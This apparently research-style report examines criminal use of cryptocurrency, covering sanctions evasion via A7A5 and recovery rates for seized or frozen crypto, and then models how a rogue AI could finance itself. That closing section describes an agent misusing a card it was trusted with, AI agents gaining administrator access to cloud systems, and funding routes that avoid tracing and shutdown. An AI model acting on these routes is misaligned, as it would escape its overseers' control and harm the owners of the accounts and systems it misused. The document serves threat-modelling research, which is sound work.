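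The evidence on oil is weaker. Reuters reported in 2024 that Venezuela's state oil company was asking many buyers to prepay half of each cargo in USDT. TRM says intermediaries have "likely" used stablecoins in ways consistent with oil trade, but gives no amount. Venezuela may have received a larger share of its oil income in stablecoins than Iran or Russia did, since it exports less and had few banks willing to deal with it, but without a total this is a guess.

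### Did sanctions reduce use or move it?

TRM Labs found that flows between sanctioned parties and ordinary, centralised exchanges fell by nearly 30% between 2024 and 2025. Flows rose by over 200% through decentralised services (programs that swap tokens without a company holding them) and high-risk services that don't check identities.

These percentages alone don't show whether the total rose or fell. Suppose sanctioned parties sent $90 through ordinary exchanges and $10 through the riskier services in 2024. After the changes, they would send $63 and $30, a total of $93, so most of the money that left ordinary exchanges would have moved to the riskier services. If they had started with $80 and $20, they would end with $56 and $60, and the total would have grown by 16%. The total rose if the riskier services started with more than about 13% of the money. The fall at ordinary exchanges may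 also be smaller than it appears, because TRM says sanctioned parties increasingly pass money through intermediary wallets, and some of it may still reach an exchange.

Global Ledger's figures for Grinex are more useful because they show both the volume it lost through centralised exchanges and the volume that replaced it. Centralised exchanges handled over 49% of Grinex's volume before the American sanctions of August 2025 and 14.5% afterwards, but its total monthly volume fell by only 12.8%. For every $100 of monthly volume before the sanctions, the part passing through centralised exchanges fell from $49 to under $13, while the rest rose from $51 to about $75. Grinex therefore replaced roughly two thirds of the volume it lost through those exchanges. Its customers were probably worse off, since smaller services tend to charge more and are more likely to fail or steal.

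Use of the token collapsed in 2026. Elliptic, another vendor, found that A7A5's average daily volume had dropped 96% from its July 2025 peak, according to 24 Канал's *Санкційна петля затягнулася*, a Ukrainian report from July 2026. Sanctions by three Western governments were only one cause. Russia's central bank tightened control over buying the token with bank cards in late 2025, and Grinex stopped accepting card deposits in April. Hackers then stole about $14 million from Grinex, which suspended operations, and activity in A7A5 fell almost immediately, according to Crystal Intelligence. The theft and the central bank's controls may have done as much damage as the sanctions. But sanctions probably made that damage worse by leaving the token dependent on a single large exchange.

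CertiK, a blockchain security company, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in a report that CoinGeek's *Will Iran follow Russia's stablecoin-sanctions playbook?* covered in June. The number of A7A5 holders more than doubled between early 2025 and May 2026, to 29,000, and CertiK saw "no observable inflection" when new sanctions arrived. But people who bought tokens last year and can't sell them still count as holders, so this number can grow even while use of the token is collapsing. CertiK also noted transfers of 102.7 billion tokens, worth about $1.3 billion, on a single day in May. Grinex had stopped operating a month earlier, so the transfers may have been the operators moving reserves rather than customers paying for goods.

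In older evidence on bitcoin, sanctions look more effective when we count dollars rather than users. Zola, Medina and Orduna (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem*, followed the listed addresses of 43 people and companies under American sanctions. Only 21 stopped receiving money and 25 stopped sending it, so the researchers judged that sanctions had worked on about half. But addresses listed for cybercrime moved about $8.3 billion before the sanctions and $3 million after, and those listed over Russia went from $39 million to $162.

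Some of that drop was inevitable, because the period before sanctions was often much longer. More importantly, anyone can create a new bitcoin address for free, and the study covered only the old ones. The study therefore shows that sanctions can make an address nearly useless, but not that its owner stopped using bitcoin.

In August 2022 the United States also sanctioned a program called Tornado Cash, a mixer, which pools many users' coins to hide who paid whom. Its daily transactions then fell by 97% on one version and 91% on another, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Crypto privacy after sanctions*. Warren puts the fall at 60%, perhaps over a longer period. Nobody could switch the program off, but the companies that gave people easy access to it stopped doing so. An American court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and the Treasury lifted the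 sanctions in March 2025.

Britain, the European Union and the United States all took new action against A7 in 2026. On 1 October, the US Treasury named A7 a significant transnational criminal organisation. Meduza's *U.S. designates Russia-linked sanctions-evasion payment network A7 a 'significant transnational criminal organization'* (2026) explains that the designation allows the Treasury to bar American institutions from transfers involving the sub-agents. A7A5 had lost most of its trading by October, but the Treasury still thought the network worth attacking and targeted the shell companies' access to banks. Meanwhile, most of a new Russian law putting cryptocurrency exchanges and brokers under the central bank's supervision took effect on 1 September, according to Money.bg's *Крипто криза*.

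## How much criminal cryptocurrency is recovered, compared with cash and bank money?

Nobody can reverse a bitcoin payment, but American agents have seized billions of dollars' worth of stolen bitcoin from people who had hidden it for years. In the formula for value kept, s is the share of their money that criminals lose through such seizures. A handful of famous cases suggest that s is above 75%, but figures for hacks, scams and ransoms as a whole suggest that it is usually far lower.

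### Returned, frozen, seized or forfeited

News reports use "recovered" for four outcomes. A thief may send the money back. An exchange or stablecoin issuer may freeze it. Police may find the private keys and move the coins to their own wallet. Or a court may order forfeiture, which makes the state the legal owner.

| Outcome | Who can move the money | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary return | The victim | The victim |
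| Freezing | Nobody, unless the company lifts the block | Unchanged |
| Seizure of keys | The police | Unchanged until a court decides |
| Forfeiture | The state | The state, which may then repay victims |

Only a voluntary return sends the money directly back to the victim. After an American forfeiture, victims often have to apply for a share through a separate process called remission. The government has discretion over these payments and doesn't guarantee full repayment, according to EIN Presswire's *Victim's Attorney*, a notice from a law firm seeking more scam victims as clients. If the government loses the forfeiture case, the coins go back to the defendant.

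### How an issuer blocks an address

The program that runs a stablecoin records how many tokens each address holds. The issuers of the largest stablecoins have special keys that let them add addresses to a blocklist, and the program rejects any transfer from an address on the list. The holder can still see the tokens on the ledger but can't spend them.

Tether can also destroy blocked tokens and issue the same number of new ones to a victim or a government. It acts on police requests and sanctions lists, among other things.

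A freeze only blocks tokens still at the address, so it doesn't help if the thief has already swapped the stolen tokens for bitcoin. The police need the key to take bitcoin out of a self-hosted wallet.

### Why old thefts stay solvable

Bitcoin's ledger still contains every payment since 2009, whereas American banks generally have to keep their records for only five years and a shop may wipe its camera footage within weeks. Suppose a thief moves stolen coins through ten addresses in 2016 and investigators can't tell who controls the last one. If police arrest an associate in 2021 and find that address in his files, they can use the same ten payments to link him to the stolen coins.

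Legal deadlines can run out before prosecutors bring charges. By the time they charged the man who hacked the exchange Bitfinex, it was too late to charge him with the hack itself, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). They instead charged him with conspiracy to launder the proceeds, which later made it harder to repay anyone.

Investigators can trace stolen coins for years but cannot recover them unless they find the private key or the coins reach a company that will freeze them.

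### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American east coast, paid a ransom of about 75 bitcoin on 8 May 2021. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*, agents followed the payment on the public ledger to an address holding 63.7 of the coins, for which the FBI had the private key. Officials didn't explain how the FBI got the key. They announced the seizure on 7 June, 30 days after the payment (Inquirer News' *US seizes $2.3 million in bitcoin paid to Colonial Pipeline hackers* (2021)).

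The FBI therefore seized 85% of the coins. The missing 15% may have been the commission of DarkSide, the gang that supplied the software.

In dollars, the result looks much worse. Colonial had paid about $4.4 million, according to *Feds seize $2.3M in cryptocurrency wallet reportedly used in Colonial Pipeline* (2021), so $2.3 million was only 52% of the ransom. The price of bitcoin had fallen from about $58,700 to $36,100 in a month. The two rates are related like this:

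**Rate in dollars = rate in coins × (price at recovery ÷ price at the crime)**

For Colonial, the recovery rate in dollars is 0.85 × 0.62, or about 0.52. The rate in coins better measures how well the investigators did, because they have no influence on the price. The rate in dollars is closer to what victims care about, at least if they keep accounts in dollars.

### Bitfinex

In August 2016 Ilya Lichtenstein hacked Bitfinex and sent himself 119,754 bitcoin, then worth about $71 million, according to TRM Labs' *Ilya Lichtenstein Sentenced for Role in Bitfinex Hack in Razzlekhan Case*. He and his wife, Heather Morgan, spent five years laundering about a fifth of the coins. The rest stayed in the wallet that had first received them.

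Agents traced some of the money to accounts in the couple's names and obtained search warrants. In one of Lichtenstein's online accounts, they found files containing the private keys to that wallet, which let them seize more than 94,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two Arrested for Alleged Conspiracy to Launder $4.5 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency*).

The recovered coins were 79% of those Lichtenstein stole in 2016, but they were worth about 51 times the dollar value of the whole theft at the time. Some 25,000 bitcoin were still missing, worth about $950 million at the same price, or 13 times the 2016 value of everything he stole.

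The government later obtained two more batches of forfeited coins, 2,818 and 12,267 bitcoin, which an expert hired by Bitfinex traced to the exchange's wallets. They bring the total to about 109,700 coins, or 92%. Paganini (2024), in *Bitfinex hacker Ilya Lichtenstein was sentenced to 5 years in prison*, reports the defence lawyer's claim that the figure was over 96%. The lawyer may have counted other property, such as the gold coins Lichtenstein bought with some of the bitcoin, and he had good reason to stress his client's help.

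Bitfinex itself has received very little. The plea agreements provided for restitution to the exchange, but in April 2025 the judge set the amount at $0. Some Bitfinex customers had argued that the bitcoin belonged to them. In the government's view, nobody counted as a victim under the mandatory restitution law, because the couple hadn't been convicted of the hack. The judge decided that the issues were too complex for a restitution hearing and sent all the claims to a separate forfeiture proceeding.

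The customers' dispute goes back to 2016, when Bitfinex responded to the hack by cutting every account by about 36%, including those the hacker hadn't touched. It gave customers a token for each dollar lost, which they could sell, redeem for cash or swap for shares. Bitfinex says it repaid everyone. But a customer who accepted about $600 for a bitcoin then would prefer to have the bitcoin, which was worth about 140 times as much in October 2026.

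Sixteen customers and companies had filed claims on time for a total of about 4,270 bitcoin, or 4.5% of the coins in Lichtenstein's original wallet. Even if all the claims succeed, most of the money could still go to Bitfinex. The government returned about $104,000 in bitcoin a few years after the hack and another $314,000 in 2023 (The Block's *Crypto exchange Bitfinex recovers $314,000 from 2016 hack*). Together, these amounts are roughly 0.01% of the $3.6 billion. Coin Insider's *U.S. Government Moves $606,000 in Bitfinex-Linked Bitcoin to Coinbase*, written almost ten years after the theft, still describes what Bitfinex will do with the coins when it receives them.

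### The coins in the popcorn tin

James Zhong found a flaw in the payment system of Silk Road, the online drug market. In September 2012 he made a few deposits and then withdrew the same money many times in rapid succession. This got him about 50,000 bitcoin, then worth around $600,000.

He kept nearly all of them for nine years. When bitcoin split into two currencies in 2017, he received 50,000 units of the new one free and exchanged them for another 3,500 bitcoin. In November 2021 agents searched his house in Georgia and found most of the coins in an underfloor safe and on a small computer in a popcorn tin, under blankets in a bathroom cupboard. The find was worth over $3.36 billion, according to the IRS's *Historic $3.36 billion cryptocurrency seizure and conviction in connection with Silk Road* (2022).

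Zhong later surrendered more. The government traced and obtained about 51,350, or 96%, of the roughly 53,500 bitcoin he had made from the crime. In dollars, the coins were worth about 5,600 times what he had taken.

The search shows a weakness of cryptocurrency as a store of criminal wealth. Zhong could keep $3.36 billion in a cupboard, and a single search was enough to find almost all of it. In $100 notes, that sum would weigh about 34 tonnes, and a criminal would have to spread it over many hiding places. Agents also found $661,900 in cash when they searched the house.

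The victim was an illegal market, so there was nobody to repay, and the United States kept the coins. By the time a judge sentenced Zhong in April 2023, the coins had lost more than half their value and were worth $1.57 billion (IRS's *Silk Road dark web fraud defendant sentenced following seizure and forfeiture* (2023)).

By contrast, the government sold the bitcoin from its earlier Silk Road seizure before a large rise in price. It received $48.2 million for 144,336 bitcoin from the laptop of the site's founder, Ross Ulbricht, or about $334 each, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Forfeiture Of $48 Million*. At the price on the day agents searched Zhong's house, the same coins would have sold for about $9.6 billion. A total for "dollars recovered" can therefore vary by a factor of 200 depending on the date of sale.

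### Seized, but whose?

In October 2025, U.S. prosecutors asked a court to forfeit 127,271 bitcoin, worth about $15 billion, that they linked to Chen Zhi, chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* calls it the largest forfeiture action in the department's history. The government already held the coins, but no court had yet granted it ownership.

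VnExpress' *Bí ẩn 127.000 Bitcoin giữa ông trùm Chen Zhi và chính phủ* points out that the number is almost identical to the 127,272 bitcoin that hackers took from LuBian, a Prince Group mining business, in December 2020. The coins were then worth $3.5 billion. Chen and his company sent the hackers about 1,500 messages on the blockchain, offering a reward for the coins' return, but never got a reply.

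American officials haven't explained how they obtained the coins. A Chinese government agency accuses the United States of carrying out the hack, and others have speculated that a friendly hacker took the coins and handed them over. Chen, who has been in Chinese custody since January 2026, denies the allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case. His lawyers argue that prosecutors can't connect the bitcoin to any crime. Prosecutors say he has no standing to make that argument.

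Measured against the LuBian theft, the recovery rate is practically 100% in coins and about 430% in dollars. But the scam victims have the strongest moral claim, and no recovery rate can be calculated for them because nobody has published a total for their losses. They also face rival claims. People with American court judgments over Iranian terrorism, including families of the 9/11 victims, have claimed the bitcoin in what appears to be the same case, according to a letter signed by a lawyer at Anderson Kill. The Bureau's *How a $15 Billion Fujian Scam Empire That Preyed on Americans* is based on more than 400 court filings, some of which allege that Chen's mining business had links to Iran. Cioffi (2026) told potential claimants in *Byteing Back* that the court has been accepting claims after the original deadline. By March 2026 the coins had lost about 40% of their value.

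Such disputes can last for years, as a British case shows. Zhimin Qian ran investment frauds in China from 2014 to 2017, bought bitcoin with the proceeds and moved to London. Police seized devices that gave access to more than 61,000 bitcoin in late 2018. Eight years later the courts still hadn't decided who owned the coins, by then worth about $5 billion, as The Block's *UK High Court rules Chinese law governs claims over $5 billion* (2026) reports.

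About 16,000 victims have joined the British proceedings. To get the bitcoin itself, they must show that they own it under Chinese law, not just that the fraudsters owe them money. They may get back only what they invested, plus interest. The British government could then keep most of the bitcoin, even if every victim were repaid in full.

### When the thief gives it back

In August 2021 an attacker exploited a mistake in the code of Poly Network, a protocol for moving tokens between blockchains, and took about $610 million. Tether quickly froze $33 million of it. The attacker began returning the rest the next day and gave up control of the last large portion within two weeks. Poly Network offered the attacker a $500,000 reward and a job as a security adviser.

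In March 2023, an attacker stole about $197 million from Euler, a lending protocol. Euler offered to let him keep a tenth, then promised $1 million to anyone who helped identify him. About three weeks later, he had returned nearly everything. The price of ether had risen in the meantime, and Euler later valued the returned money at about $240 million, or 122% of the loss.

These are among the highest recovery rates for any large crime, although police seized nothing in either case. Both thefts were so large and so public that the attackers would have had difficulty selling what they took, and both attackers risked prison if anyone identified them. An offer of immunity or a reward may have looked better than keeping money they couldn't safely spend, but such offers only persuade thieves who are afraid of arrest.

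### Bybit

The thieves who robbed Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange, had much less to fear. On 21 February 2025 hackers tampered with the software Bybit used to approve transfers. Staff signed what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, which gave the hackers control of ether and related tokens worth $1.46 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea within days.

Bybit published the addresses that received the stolen money, so anyone could watch it move, and offered a reward of a tenth of anything recovered, up to about $140 million in total. Two months later its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 69% of the money was still traceable, 28% was not, and about 4% had been frozen. The frozen part was worth some $56 million at the price at the time of the theft. A protocol also recovered tokens worth roughly $43 million in the first days. If Zhou's 4% excludes those tokens, the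 total frozen or recovered was about 7%.

Bybit borrowed money to cover the loss, so its customers could still withdraw their deposits. The gap between 69% and 4% shows how little tracing achieves by itself. The hackers moved their coins through services that wouldn't or couldn't freeze them, and American agents couldn't search houses in Pyongyang.

Banks stopped or returned more than nine tenths of the money in the attack on Bangladesh's central bank, whereas the Bybit hackers may have kept control of more than nine tenths of what they took.

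### The cases side by side

| Case | Taken | Returned, seized or frozen | Rate in coins | Rate in dollars | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poly Network | About $610 million | Nearly all, by the thief | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 2 weeks |
| Euler | $197 million | About $240 million, by the thief | Nearly 100% | 122% | 3 weeks |
| Colonial Pipeline | 75 BTC ($4.4 million) | 63.7 BTC ($2.3 million) seized | 85% | 52% | 30 days |
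| Bybit | $1.46 billion | $56–99 million frozen or clawed back | 4–7% | 4–7%, at the original price | 2 months |
| Prince Group (LuBian coins) | 127,272 BTC ($3.5 billion) | 127,271 BTC ($15 billion) in US custody | Nearly 100% | About 430% | Under 5 years |
| Bitfinex, first seizure | 119,754 BTC ($71 million) | 94,643 BTC ($3.6 billion) | 79% | About 51 times | 5½ years |
| Zhong | 53,500 BTC (the first 50,000 worth about $600,000) | 51,350 BTC ($3.4 billion) | 96% | About 5,600 times | 9 years |

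A few lucky holdings account for most of the bitcoin that the American government has. The Block puts its total at an estimated 328,372 bitcoin, worth $27.3 billion in October 2026. The coins from Zhong, the Prince Group and Lichtenstein's original wallet come to about 273,000, or 83% of that. (The government has sold some of Zhong's coins, so the true share is a little lower.)

At October's price, those 273,000 coins would be worth about $22.7 billion. When the thieves took them, they were worth less than $3.6 billion, nearly all of it from the LuBian theft. About 84% of the value therefore comes from the rise in bitcoin's price rather than from policing. Zhong and Lichtenstein were also unusual in keeping their bitcoin for years. If they had sold it immediately and spent the money, there would have been very little to seize.

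### Recovery across all hacks and scams

PeckShield, a blockchain security company with services to sell, publishes yearly totals for losses and recoveries.

| Year | Lost to hacks and scams | Recovered or frozen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.61 billion | $675 million | 26% |
| 2024 | $3.01 billion | $489 million | 16% |
| 2025 | $4.04 billion | $335 million | 8% |

One or two cases can change the recovery rate for a whole year. Euler's $197 million would be 29% of the total recovered in 2023, and the Bybit theft made up over a third of losses in 2025. Without that theft and the $56 million frozen in the case, the 2025 rate would be about 11%. The fall in the rate since 2023 therefore partly reflects which thefts happened to occur. Still, the amount recovered fell in both years while losses rose.

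These figures also overstate scam victims' chances of getting their money back. PeckShield's total for 2025 includes only about $1.4 billion from scams, while TRM Labs counted $35 billion sent to fraud schemes. Dividing the $335 million by TRM's totals for fraud and hacks gives less than 1%. PeckShield must have missed some recoveries, but the rate would reach its 8% only if it had missed nine out of every ten dollars recovered.

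An ordinary case recovers far less than Bitfinex did. In November 2026 a federal judge in New York State ordered the forfeiture of $674,470 in cryptocurrency from an investment scam, according to CoinLab's *US court forfeits $674K in crypto tied to investment scam* (2026). The average reported loss from investment fraud in 2024 was $137,119, according to the U.S. Treasury, so the forfeited money would repay about five victims with average losses. It would take nearly 10,000 forfeitures of that size to cover all the investment fraud losses reported in 2024.

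### Frozen stablecoins

Tether said early in 2026 that it had frozen about $4.2 billion of its tokens over links to crime, including $3.5 billion since 2023. The freezes since 2023 average roughly $1.1 billion a year, far more than the police recover in most years.

Tether's freezes still amount to less than 1% of the roughly $129 billion in stablecoins that reached illicit addresses in 2025, according to Chainalysis's figures. But much of that $129 billion was in A7A5, another issuer's stablecoin, which Tether can't freeze. The freezes equal nearly 4% of the roughly $30 billion in stablecoins that went to criminals other than sanctioned entities. Some of the frozen tokens belonged to sanctioned parties, though, so the true rate for other criminals is probably lower.

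The comparison is rough in other ways. The receipts can include the same token more than once, and a freeze can affect an innocent person who accepted tainted tokens. Tether's total also doesn't measure how much victims got back.

The power to freeze stablecoins probably doesn't make them a bad choice for most criminals, though. If s is about 4% and the price of bitcoin falls 20%, a stablecoin is safer than bitcoin.

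### Ransoms

No agency appears to publish a yearly figure for recovered ransoms. American officials have announced some seizures besides Colonial's, including $6.1 million in 2021 from an alleged member of the REvil gang and $2.8 million in 2025 from a man accused of running the Zeppelin ransomware. These amounts are very small compared with the nearly $2.1 billion in ransom payments that American institutions reported from 2022 to 2024. Twenty seizures the size of Colonial's would total $46 million, about 2% of those payments.

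The FBI has done better at preventing ransom payments than at recovering them. It spent months inside the Hive gang's systems and gave victims the keys to unlock their files. By its own estimate, this saved them $130 million in ransoms, more than 50 times what it seized in the Colonial case. Recovery rates don't include that money because the gang never received it.

### Can banks do better?

When a victim reports a fraudulent bank transfer quickly, the FBI's Recovery Asset Team asks the receiving bank to hold the money. In 2024 the team acted on about $848 million in transfers and got banks to hold $562 million, or 66%, down from 71% in 2023. Nothing comparable exists for cryptocurrency, although some thieves have returned what they stole.

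The 66% covers only the transfers the team tried to stop. Victims must notice and report the fraud, usually within about three days, before the criminals move the money on. Many victims of investment scams take months to realise anything is wrong.

Internet crime losses reported to the FBI exceeded $16 billion in 2024, according to the U.S. Treasury. The $562 million that banks held was about 3.5% of that. More than half of the reported losses involved cryptocurrency, which banks often can't recall. Without those losses, the rate is about 8%. The Treasury thinks actual losses were probably tens of billions of dollars higher than reported. If they were $20 billion higher, banks held about 1.6% of the total.

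Business email compromise is the most favourable case for the banks, because companies often notice a missing payment within days. Companies reported about $2.8 billion in losses from it in 2024. Even if all the money the team held had come from this crime, it would be about 20% of those losses. Some banks also stop suspicious payments before they leave, and those payments never appear as losses. Counting them would improve the banks' record, but nobody has a reliable total.

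### How much criminal money do states confiscate?

Estimated recovery rates for criminal money of all kinds are very low. In its 2011 study, UNODC estimated that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the proceeds that criminals launder through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. In *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016), Europol estimated that authorities in the European Union provisionally seized or froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and ultimately confiscated 1.1%.

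Half of what European authorities froze therefore did not become state property in that period. If the same were true of the cryptocurrency cases, the announced seizures would be double the amount eventually confiscated. Both estimates include cash, but neither study gives a separate rate for it. Police can seize cash only when they find it, so its rate is unlikely to be much better than the average.

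Like estimates of global money laundering, these percentages are uncertain because nobody knows how much criminals earn. If the true proceeds were half of Europol's estimate, the confiscation rate would double, but only to 2.2%.

A hack's recovery rate also isn't directly comparable to Europol's 1.1%, which is a share of everything criminals earn, much of which they spend on wages, drugs and rent within weeks. A hacker who takes $600 million at once can't spend it that fast, so more of it is left to recover. A large bank theft would be the fairest comparison, but there have been too few to calculate a recovery rate.

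### Famous cases are successes

Recovery rates look higher than they are when prosecutors announce only the cases they have won. Suppose hackers commit 100 thefts of $10 million each, and police solve five and seize 90% of the money in those. If the press covers only those five, readers will see a recovery rate of 90%, but the rate across all the thefts is 4.5%.

The FBI's 66% has a similar problem. The team counts its failures, but the figure excludes transfers that go unreported or are reported a month late. Researchers can see large cryptocurrency thefts on the ledger whether or not anyone solves them, so PeckShield's rates are less selective than a list of court cases, at least for hacks. Scam payments look much like any other payments until a victim complains.

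Recovery rates are high for some crimes. Attackers who exploit a protocol have sometimes returned almost everything, and police can seize nearly all of a hoard if its owner lives where they can carry out a search warrant. The recovery rate for hacks as a whole, 8–26%, compares well with the 1–2% that European authorities froze or confiscated, even allowing for the different denominators. There is no good evidence of high rates for ransomware or investment scams, and the Bybit theft suggests that rates are very low for North Korea's thefts.

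The chance of recovering money depends as much on time as on the type of crime. In the first three days after a fraud, a victim who paid by bank transfer has a much better chance than one who paid in bitcoin. After a month, the money has usually left the receiving bank, and a recall is unlikely to work. Bitcoin that a thief hasn't spent can still be found nine years later, though by then the courts may disagree about who should have it.

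## What does the criminal record imply for a rogue AI?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts for its own ends, outside the control of its developer or anyone else. Nobody has documented one that supports itself financially. Researchers study the possibility because an AI that could pay for its own computers would not depend on people who might stop paying for them.

The record of human crime looks reassuring. Criminals have strong reasons to hide money and can use any medium they like, yet most of their money probably moves without cryptocurrency. If cryptocurrency helps them so little, it might not help a rogue AI much either.

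This argument depends on criminals freely choosing what works best, and on an AI having much the same options. But criminals' choices are less free than they seem, and an AI's options would be very different.

### Why criminals' habits are a poor guide

Criminals prefer cash largely because many of them are paid in it. Street dealers take banknotes, while ransomware gangs get their money online and rely mainly on cryptocurrency. A rogue AI would also get its money online, so the average across all criminals is a poor guide to what it would do.

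Criminals also stick to what they know. Kruisbergen and colleagues thought some of the Dutch offenders in their files might not have understood cryptocurrency. An AI wouldn't have that problem. In *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, AI models were good at cryptocurrency transactions but failed completely at a simulated identity check like those banks use.

A rogue AI differs most from a human criminal in its options for holding and moving money. It can't lawfully open a bank account in its own name. Qu, Zhao and colleagues note in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) that legal systems don't recognise AI software as an independent legal actor. Cash is often a criminal's best alternative to cryptocurrency, but an AI would need a person to hold it.

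### Accounts in other people's names

A rogue AI could still reach the banking system through human helpers, companies, stolen identities or accounts that somebody had trusted it with.

Human helpers may or may not know whom they work for. Qu and colleagues mention RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can already hire people for physical tasks. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as browsing, writing code and buying things.) But money mules usually keep 20% or more of what they receive from fraud victims, and an AI could do very little about a mule who kept all of it.

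A company can own a bank account, but people have to register the company and answer the bank's questions about who controls it. In practice, a rogue AI would still need a human helper, and there would be more paperwork than if it used the helper's own account. With a stolen identity, the AI wouldn't need a willing helper, but it would have to get past the bank's checks, and the real person may notice.

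An AI might find it easiest to misuse an account it already has permission to use. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) lists products from companies such as Visa and Mastercard that let agents make purchases for consumers. Suppose a firm gives its agent a card to spend $500 a month on software, and the agent spends the money on a server for itself. The bank would see an ordinary payment by a customer it knows. But the firm could cancel the card as soon as it read the statement, and the sums would be small.

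For some AI systems, the best alternative to cryptocurrency may be to steal computing power rather than pay for it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an episode in which AI agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems without buying anything. OpenAI attributes such behaviour, including the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to attempts to complete cybersecurity tests.

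### Closer comparisons

A rogue AI is much more like an online extortionist than a drug dealer, because extortionists need cryptocurrency to collect large ransoms from a distance. An AI that sold a service, ran a scam or demanded a ransom would also have trouble collecting payment without it.

Sanctioned states also resemble an AI in that banks refuse them as customers. But North Korea needs brokers to make its stolen coins usable, and Russia's A7 network needed bank accounts to pay suppliers. Cryptocurrency is more valuable to those excluded from banks, but they still have to find sellers who accept it.

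Ransomware gangs and North Korea are better guides to how a rogue AI could receive money than to how it could spend it. A rogue AI couldn't walk into a shop, as a gang member can, and it wouldn't have what North Korea has, which is territory, diplomats and police who won't arrest its hackers.

### Tracing, freezing and brokers

The public ledger records an AI's payments as permanently as anyone else's, and an issuer can freeze a stablecoin whether a person or a program holds the key. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new payment systems for AI agents run overwhelmingly on stablecoins, whose issuers, Circle and Tether, freeze tokens. A rogue AI could hold bitcoin instead, but it would face the same price swings as a human criminal.

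A rogue AI might depend less on brokers than human criminals do. It may have less use for houses or cars than for computers to run on, and Qu and colleagues list services that sell cloud computing or access to AI models for cryptocurrency. If the AI spent its coins on these services, it would avoid the cost of cashing out.

But when a rogue AI pays for a server, the payment may lead investigators to the machine the AI is running on, whereas a drug dealer's restaurant bill shows only where the dealer once ate. If investigators can link the payment to the hosting company, they can ask the company to switch off the server.

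Nobody can imprison an AI, so the nearest thing to arresting one is shutting it down. An AI that had copies elsewhere would have less to lose from a shutdown and might take risks that a person wouldn't. It might also ignore the kind of offer that persuaded the attackers of Euler and Poly Network to return what they had stolen. Its human helpers could still go to prison, so they would charge more and be more likely to talk to investigators.

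Trust is a bigger problem for an AI than for most criminals. Chinese laundering networks rely on relatives and longtime acquaintances. A new AI has no reputation, can't sue a broker who cheats it, and may have no way to threaten him. Marino and Juels think smart contracts could help. These are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out automatically when a condition is met, so the buyer and seller don't need to trust each other.

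But the program has to check whether the condition has been met. Allen and colleagues explain that a blockchain can check that information came from a particular source, but not that it is true. This is enough for swapping one token for another, but it works less well for renting a server for a month, because the contract can't easily check whether the server worked.

A person can hide a private key in a drawer, but an AI running on a rented machine has to use its key there, where the machine's owner may be able to copy it. Some processors can keep the key secret from the owner, though the AI would then have to rely on the manufacturer.

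### The same money with and without a bank

We can use the formula from the start, value kept = V(1 − f)(1 − s), to see how much the alternatives matter. Suppose a rogue AI has earned $100,000 online and wants to spend it on computing power. The rates below are only plausible assumptions, because there is no record of any such AI.

| Route | f (fees) | s (expected loss) | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
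| Cryptocurrency, spent directly on computing | 5% | 20% | $76,000 |
| A hired helper's bank account | 30% | 25% | $52,500 |
| Cryptocurrency, converted to bank money first | 32% | 30% | $47,600 |

The expected loss now includes theft by helpers or hackers, as well as freezing and seizure. In the last row, a broker takes 15% and a helper takes 20% of what is left, so the AI keeps 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, before any losses.

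If the AI can find a helper with a bank account, the advantage of spending cryptocurrency directly is $76,000 − $52,500, or $23,500. If we assume it cannot, the alternative is worth nothing and the advantage more than triples, to $76,000.

The advantage disappears if the seller of computing power wants to be paid through a bank. The AI then keeps $47,600, which is $4,900 less than if it had used the helper from the start. If it could take $80,000 worth of computing power without paying, that would be better than using either kind of money.

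Seizures would have to raise the expected loss on cryptocurrency from 20% to about 45% before the helper became the better choice. But the formula leaves out shutdown, as it left out prison for human criminals. If paying in cryptocurrency adds a 35% chance that investigators find the AI's server and switch it off before it has used what it bought, the expected value of cryptocurrency falls from $76,000 to $49,400. The helper's account is then slightly better, provided that the helper doesn't also lead investigators to the server.

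### Could an AI earn enough?

All of this assumes that the AI already has money. In 2024 METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, analysed "rogue replication", in which AI systems copy themselves and pay for the copies. Its example of how they could earn money was business email compromise. Companies reported losing $3 billion to this fraud in 2025, so AI systems that captured 5% of it would take in $150 million a year.

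A twentieth is a generous assumption, because the AI systems would have to compete with experienced fraudsters for the same victims. This fraud relies on bank transfers, so an AI that committed it would need money mules, just as human fraudsters do. After their 20% fee, it would have at most $120 million. A rogue AI might therefore become rich this way with little help from cryptocurrency.

Qu and colleagues set out the condition for an AI to support itself:

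**Expected revenue ≥ cost of running the model + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts**

They report one agent that wrote over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. The earnings figure comes from the developer's own LinkedIn post. They also cite an AI model that costs about $1 an hour to run, according to its developer, or about $168 a week. An agent with that income and cost would have about $32 a week left for everything else on the list.

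If the AI had no other costs, it would need a little over five weeks to save one week's running costs for a copy of itself. According to Qu and colleagues, a group of copies survives only if new copies start faster than hosting companies and others shut down old ones. At this income, the group would shrink if the average copy lasted less than about five weeks.

AI systems also have a weak record on ordinary work. Qu and colleagues quote a 2.5% success rate from a 2025 test of freelance projects, including 3D modelling and architectural design. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is probably out of date.

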